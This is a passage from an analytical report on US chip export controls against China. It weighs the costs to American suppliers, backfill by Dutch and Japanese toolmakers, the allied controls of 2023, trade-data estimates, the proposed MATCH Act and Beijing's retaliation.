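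On this evidence, the controls probably increased demand for Chinese substitutes more than they improved their quality. That could change as Chinese firms gain experience, and Wessner's warning is mainly about the longer term. Reversing the controls is unlikely to remove the incentive to seek substitutes, because Chinese companies now know that Washington can cut them off again.

### What affected American suppliers lost

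The most careful study of costs is *Securing Technological Leadership?* by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2024 and revised in 2025. They collected every addition of a Chinese organisation to three BIS restriction lists and matched the names to a database of companies' suppliers and customers. Their analysis of share prices covers 250 events between 2010 and 2022, affecting 156 American suppliers.

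They first compared each supplier's share price with the price a standard model would predict from movements in the wider market. In the 20 days after a customer's listing, affected shares fell 2.5 per cent more than predicted. The average loss was $857 million per supplier, or about $130 billion across all 156.

They then compared the suppliers with firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers. The comparison covered the three years before and after a listing. Affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 per cent, their employment by 6.6 per cent, and their operating profit by an amount equal to a quarter of its average. Banks lent them less and charged them more. Capital spending did not fall significantly, which suggests that the companies cut staff before long-term investment. The study did not measure research spending.

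The suppliers also gave up more Chinese business than the law required. They ended relationships with unlisted Chinese customers 50 to 75 per cent more often, and formed 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues attribute this to fear of future controls, or of unlisted customers passing goods on to listed ones. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not make up the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries. The listed Chinese firms, however, found enough new suppliers in China to keep their total number of suppliers about the same.

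These figures describe the listing of particular customers, not the October 2022 rules. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* presents the 2.5 per cent fall as a response to the announcement of 7 October 2022, but that figure is an average over 250 events. CSIS also reports more direct but cruder evidence for that date: an index of the 30 largest US semiconductor companies fell 8 per cent after the announcement and later recovered.

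The $130 billion may have been partly temporary as well. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* (2025), a later New York Fed study of investment funds, found that affected suppliers' share prices recovered. A wave of selling may have pushed prices too low, or investors may have wanted higher returns for holding riskier shares. In the second case, the recovery doesn't mean that the lost business came back.

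### A model of a complete break

Opponents of the controls often cite a much larger estimate of future losses. *Decoupling Risks*, published in November 2025 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, modelled the effects of US chip companies losing every sale to China, which is far more than any government has proposed. It also modelled three smaller losses.

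| Share of Chinese sales lost | First-year revenue lost | Fall in annual R&D |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent (complete break) | $77 billion | $14 billion |
| 50 per cent | $38 billion | $7 billion |
| 25 per cent | $19 billion | $3 billion |
| 10 per cent (listed companies only) | $8 billion | $1 billion |

In the complete break scenario, research and development (R&D) falls by 24 per cent, from $56.2 billion to about $43 billion. This result follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. China provided 24 per cent of US chip companies' revenue in 2024, and ITIF assumes that the companies would keep spending 17.7 per cent of revenue on R&D, so losing the Chinese revenue reduces R&D by the same proportion.

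The actual controls are closer to the two mildest cases, in which research falls by roughly 2 to 6 per cent. Even those losses are assumed, not measured. ITIF also assumes that Washington does not use the foreign direct product rule, so foreign companies can take over American sales. It further assumes that American firms cannot redirect their chips to other buyers. For AI chips, both assumptions probably overstate the losses.

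### Growing sales and missing sales

American toolmakers' revenue figures show no obvious damage. In Allen's CSIS data, the Chinese revenue of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figures are partly estimated). *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that the share of each leading toolmaker's worldwide revenue that came from Chinese state-owned firms more than doubled between 2022 and 2024.

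Much of this growth was probably stockpiling. Chinese plants bought machines early because they expected tighter rules, and in July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM International told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to absorb them all. The plants would otherwise have made some of these purchases in later years. The toolmakers also moved work abroad. In 2021 the three American firms' equipment sales to China were 1.6 times the value of all such equipment shipped there from the United States, and by 2024 the ratio had risen to 3.1. Allen links the change to export controls that applied only to goods shipped from the United States. Moving work abroad protected the companies' revenue but reduced American factory work, a loss that does not appear in their accounts.

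Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, double that of a year earlier. Licensed data-centre sales to China made up $2.4 billion, or about 2 per cent. This growth does not show that the controls cost Nvidia nothing. Their cost is the difference between what Nvidia sold and what it would have sold without them, which can be large even when a worldwide boom raises total sales.

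Without restrictions, Nvidia's Chinese revenue for the quarter might have been about $36 billion. This rough estimate assumes that China would have accounted for 24 per cent of Nvidia's sales, the same as its share of world chip demand in 2024, and that Nvidia's other sales would have stayed the same. It is probably too high, because TSMC can make only so many chips, and when they are scarce, one that Nvidia cannot send to China goes to another buyer. Part of the shortfall in 2026 also came from Beijing's restrictions rather than Washington's.

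Losing Chinese sales therefore threatens research more at some companies than at others. Nvidia can fund its next chips from sales elsewhere, so the loss is unlikely to hold back its designs. A smaller supplier that loses a major Chinese customer and finds no replacement has less to spend, and the New York Fed's findings on revenue and jobs make cuts to its research more plausible. Allen doubts that extra revenue would produce a lasting lead, because China would copy the machines it bought and keep funding its own. His objection is stronger for equipment, which engineers can take apart and study, than for AI chips, which China can design but cannot yet make in large numbers.

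## Acting alone or with the Netherlands and Japan

A lost sale hurts American firms most when a foreign competitor gets it instead. Suppose BIS refuses Lam Research a licence to sell a Chinese chip plant an etching machine, which cuts the printed pattern into the silicon. If Japanese law allows it, the plant can buy an equivalent machine from Tokyo Electron and make the same chips. Tokyo Electron can then spend the revenue from that sale on research.

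Backfill can also weaken American firms outside China. Dutch and Japanese companies had increasingly stayed out of the types of machine that American firms dominate because, as CSIS explains, developing a rival product could cost them billions of dollars and win only a small, unprofitable share of the market. An American ban makes developing one more attractive by removing American competition in China. Once Chinese orders have paid for the new machine, the companies can sell it everywhere else too. Estevez, then head of BIS, accepted the basic point in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), recorded three weeks after the rules. If he stopped an American firm from shipping something that was available all over the world, he said, "I'm really not doing anything."

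### Where backfill was possible in 2022

The risk varied a great deal from one product to another.

| Product or service | Main suppliers | Could others replace American supply in October 2022? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | Nvidia, AMD | No. The foreign direct product rule covered factories abroad that used American technology. |
| The 11 listed types of advanced chipmaking machine | Applied Materials, Lam Research | Not at once, but Tokyo Electron and ASM International could develop substitutes. |
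| Machines that suit both older and advanced chips | American, Dutch and Japanese firms | Yes, where a Dutch or Japanese firm already sold an equivalent. |
| Repairs and maintenance at advanced plants | The toolmakers' engineers | Yes, if neither the engineer nor the employer was American. |
| Deep ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML, Nikon, Canon | There was almost no American supply to replace, and Chinese plants could keep buying. |
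| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | No. The Dutch government had blocked sales to China since 2019. |

SMIC could get past the 14-nanometre limit with deep ultraviolet machines, an older type of lithography equipment. The best of them, called immersion machines, shine light through a layer of water to print finer patterns.

Estimates of how soon substitutes for the 11 American machines could arrive ranged from months to years. Estevez said only that foreign firms could develop them "over time". Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, thought Tokyo Electron and ASM International could do so within months, so Chinese plants might have them in 2023. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American equipment on its own, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. On any of these estimates, Washington had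 little time to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to join the controls.

### From the American rules to the allied ones

The White House had been discussing equipment controls with the Netherlands and Japan since President Biden took office in January 2021, but had not reached an agreement. Estevez said in October 2022 that the United States had moved first because national security required it. Allies had also told the United States that it needed "skin in the game", and he called the rules a down payment. He expected a deal soon, but Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, later said it could take up to nine months.

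According to Rasser and Wolf, the Dutch had two objections. They were willing to block sales to military users, but thought machines that mostly made commercial chips posed too indirect a threat. Dutch companies also stood to lose sales. ASM International expected the American rules to cut its Chinese sales by 40 per cent. China provided about 16 per cent of its revenue of roughly $1.7 billion, so the loss would be around $110 million a year. ASML earned nearly 15 per cent of its revenue in China. Japan was more sympathetic to Washington, but had no reason to act unless the Netherlands did.

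In late January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the US controls. Some officials preferred the word "understanding" to "deal" because they still had details to settle, and none of the three governments published the terms. CSIS thought they were keeping quiet to make Chinese retaliation less likely. People with knowledge of the talks told CSIS that the Netherlands and Japan would stop their firms from selling replacements for American equipment and would restrict exports of their own advanced lithography machines.

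Japan's controls, which covered 23 types of equipment, took effect on 23 July 2023. The Dutch controls followed on 1 September and covered ASML's more advanced immersion machines. Chinese companies therefore had almost 11 months after the American rules, and seven after the understanding, to buy machines they expected to lose access to.

They used the time. In December 2023 China's total imports of chipmaking equipment were nearly double those of a year earlier.

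### What the trade data show

The most detailed measurement of this surge is in *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It uses monthly export figures from January 2017 to August 2024 for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore and Malaysia. It covers 32 customs categories of chips, wafers and chipmaking equipment through four rounds of American controls, in June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023. It leaves out restrictions on individual companies such as Huawei.

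A simple comparison of exports before and after the controls would mix their effect with everything else that happened in those years, including a pandemic and a chip shortage. Bonnet and colleagues therefore used a triple-difference method, which in simplified form is:

Effect = (change in controlled goods sent to China − change in controlled goods sent elsewhere) − (change in other goods sent to China − change in other goods sent elsewhere)

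The first bracket removes worldwide swings in demand for a product. The second removes anything that affected all semiconductor trade with China, such as a slowdown in its economy. The main results are:

| Exports to China | Estimated effect of the US controls |
|---|---|
| US chips | Down 21.6 to 36 per cent, depending on the statistical model |
| US equipment | No significant change |
| Other countries' chips | No significant change on average |
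| Other countries' equipment | Up 66.2 per cent |
| EU equipment | Up 139 per cent |
| Singaporean equipment | Up 94 per cent |
| Japanese equipment | Up 65 per cent |
| Taiwanese equipment | Down 37.7 per cent |
| Taiwanese chips | Down 25.8 per cent |

The 66.2 per cent rise is worth about $11.45 billion a year above the average before the controls. It grew with each round that covered equipment, from 28 per cent for October 2022 to 74.2 per cent for November 2023, and became clear only after about eight months. For the October 2022 rules, that was the summer of 2023, shortly before the Japanese and Dutch controls took effect.

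This differs from the Lam and Tokyo Electron example. American equipment exports did not fall, as they should have if foreign firms had simply taken over American orders. China mostly bought extra machines. Bonnet and colleagues attribute part of the surge to fear of Dutch and Japanese controls, and the European increase probably includes many lithography machines, which American firms do not compete to sell. However, the American share of China's equipment imports did fall, while Europe's rose by around 8 per cent.

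The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. China was subsidising new chip plants at the same time, and if those subsidies raised demand specifically for the machines that BIS controlled, the estimate would include an increase that the controls did not cause. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for shifts in Chinese demand for broader groups of products, the estimated rise fell from 66 per cent to about 37 per cent, which was still a clear result. The increase may also not have come entirely from foreign competitors. American toolmakers had moved some production abroad, so part of Singapore's exports may have come from American-owned factories.

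The figures for chips also need careful interpretation. Bonnet and colleagues convert them into an equivalent export tax, assuming that a 1 per cent tax reduces exports by 5 per cent, so the 21.6 per cent fall in American chip exports equals a tax of 4.3 per cent (21.6 ÷ 5). That seems very mild for rules under which BIS refuses most applications by default, probably because customs categories combine AI chips with ordinary processors and memory, which American firms could still sell, and the average hides a much steeper fall in exports of the chips that BIS meant to stop.

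### Was Washington right to move first?

CSIS called the October 2022 rules a "major diplomatic gamble" that succeeded when the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join. Without those two countries, the United States would have given up revenue and created stronger competitors, with almost no effect on the Chinese army. Rasser and Wolf had defended the timing of the rules before the two countries agreed. Critics of the chip limits argued that the United States should save its leverage, because the computing power needed to train a leading AI model was doubling about every ten months and a later ban would hurt China more. Rasser and Wolf replied that nobody could forecast this reliably, since researchers might find ways to train models with less computing power and Nvidia was about to sell a much better chip, the H100.

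The alternative was to secure the allies' agreement first. Bonnet and colleagues conclude that coordinated controls may achieve security goals more effectively and with fewer side effects. American toolmakers also wanted coordination, and Estevez said they were especially keen for the rules to bind their foreign competitors. On this view, by acting alone for months, the United States caused its firms to lose Chinese orders and gave China warning to stock up elsewhere.

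The warning did damage, but waiting would probably have done more. Chinese plants were already stockpiling, and a longer negotiation would have let them stockpile equipment from all three countries at once. The larger mistake was the seven-month delay between the January 2023 understanding and the Dutch controls, when Chinese buyers could guess which equipment would be restricted and still order it. Controls that took effect on the day they were announced would have prevented many of these orders, but the Dutch and Japanese governments first had to write new regulations. The argument about lost American orders is weaker, since American equipment exports held up. Still, they might have grown as fast as Europe's if BIS had not restricted them.

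In 2021, Segal's team found that allies might coordinate with Washington and still decline to restrict China. The Netherlands and Japan did later agree to restrictions, and the Dutch have tightened theirs several times since. But both countries agreed under American pressure, and they kept control over how far the restrictions went. Segal's caution therefore holds up better on the scope of allied controls than on whether allies would adopt any.

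### What the allied controls leave out

Part of the difference in scope is legal. Many export control powers, in the United States and elsewhere, apply only where there is a link to weapons of mass destruction. According to CSIS, this helps explain why BIS wrote at such length about Chinese nuclear weapons and missiles in justifying its rules. Governments can also agree on common control lists through bodies such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates controls on goods with civilian and military uses. Extreme ultraviolet machines had been under multilateral control for years, but the other equipment Washington wanted to restrict had not. Adding it would have been difficult because the group's members include Russia and struggle to reach consensus.

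The clearest gap between American and allied controls is in services. The October 2022 rules stopped Americans from maintaining machines at advanced Chinese plants, but a Dutch engineer working for a Dutch company could continue. The allies have "catch-all" powers to stop their citizens from helping weapons programmes, but Rasser and Wolf thought that persuading them to apply these powers to advanced Chinese chip plants, as BIS had done, was "a bridge too far". This matters because, in McGuire's account, Dutch and Japanese maintenance has helped SMIC improve its yields.

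It can also be hard to tell how strict the allies' controls are. The Dutch government can move from judging licence applications case by case to refusing them by default, without publishing the change. So members of Congress cannot compare Dutch and American controls from the published rules alone.

### The MATCH Act

Congress is considering whether to close these gaps through American law. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) reports that the bill was introduced in the House on 2 April 2026, has 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors, and was advanced by the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 22 April. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the original bill would have banned sales of deep ultraviolet lithography machines throughout China, named five Chinese chip firms for restriction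 and given allies 150 days to match the American rules.

A substitute text for the committee's April meeting, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), left more of the choices to officials and allowed more time:

1. Within 90 days of the Act becoming law, US agencies identify the "chokepoint" machines that China cannot match and the Chinese plants that make advanced chips.
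2. US diplomats ask allies to control those machines throughout China, to refuse supplies to the listed plants by default, and to require licences for servicing them.
3. Within 240 days, the agencies either certify that every supplier country has complied or name those that have not. The commerce secretary can extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days.
4. The Commerce Department extends American controls to the machines and services of the countries named.

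The last step would reach very far, because the text covers foreign goods with any controlled American content, as well as goods containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. Since every chip factory uses some American equipment, almost any modern machine with a chip would qualify. Washington could also act indirectly by restricting essential components. The text mentions deep ultraviolet light sources as a possible chokepoint, and ASML gets its light sources from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego.

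Supporters see the Act as a way to put American toolmakers and their competitors under the same rules. The Joint Research Centre's figures support their case by showing how much equipment China bought from countries with looser controls. Opponents can cite the same figures as evidence of what happens when Washington acts without agreement. The Act could also repeat the stockpiling of 2023, since its 240-day deadline would give Chinese plants time to stock up. Any extension is conditional on steps to prevent stockpiling, but the first 240 days carry no such condition.

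By late November, Congress was negotiating whether to attach the Act to the annual defence policy bill, according to Stan's *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (2026). Stan reported a 150-day deadline for allies, so the version under negotiation may be stricter than the April substitute. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, said that his country would "not simply be told what to do" and would ask the US administration not to enforce the Act if it passed. Xinhua, China's state news agency, quoted him in *Roundup* (2026) as saying that the link to the defence bill had made adoption much more likely, and that removing that link was now his government's main priority.

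Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said on 30 November that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Dutch members of parliament argued in a letter to American lawmakers that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological advantage it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Rob Jetten would appeal to Congress directly. The Act had not become law as of 5 December.

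Sojun Park has proposed a less confrontational approach, in which Washington would offset the costs that controls impose on its allies. Rasser and Wolf similarly suggested in 2022 that orders from new American chip plants could replace the Chinese revenue of ASML and ASM International. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. The April text calls for officials to report on what further incentives allies might need, but does not fund any.

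### Retaliation from Beijing

Allies also have to consider how China might retaliate. In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its controls, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and other electronics. China dominates the production of both. The requirement applied to buyers everywhere, so it put pressure on the Netherlands and Japan as well as the United States. In December 2024, a day after BIS announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory, China banned sales of the two metals to the United States. It suspended the ban in November 2025.

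China has since prepared a legal response to measures such as the MATCH Act. On 7 April 2026, five days after the bill was introduced, the State Council issued regulations against what it considers unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's People's Daily Online, says that the regulations allow countermeasures when a foreign country's extraterritorial measures violate international law and harm China's sovereignty, security or development interests.

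These regulations give the Dutch government another reason to insist on deciding for itself. They target countries that apply their laws beyond their borders, so they fit an American ban on Dutch machines much better than a ban the Dutch impose themselves. Under the MATCH Act, ASML could face American penalties if it serviced a machine in China and Chinese countermeasures if it refused. China could still punish the Netherlands for its own controls, as the timing of the gallium and germanium rules suggests, but the Dutch government would at least have chosen to take that risk.
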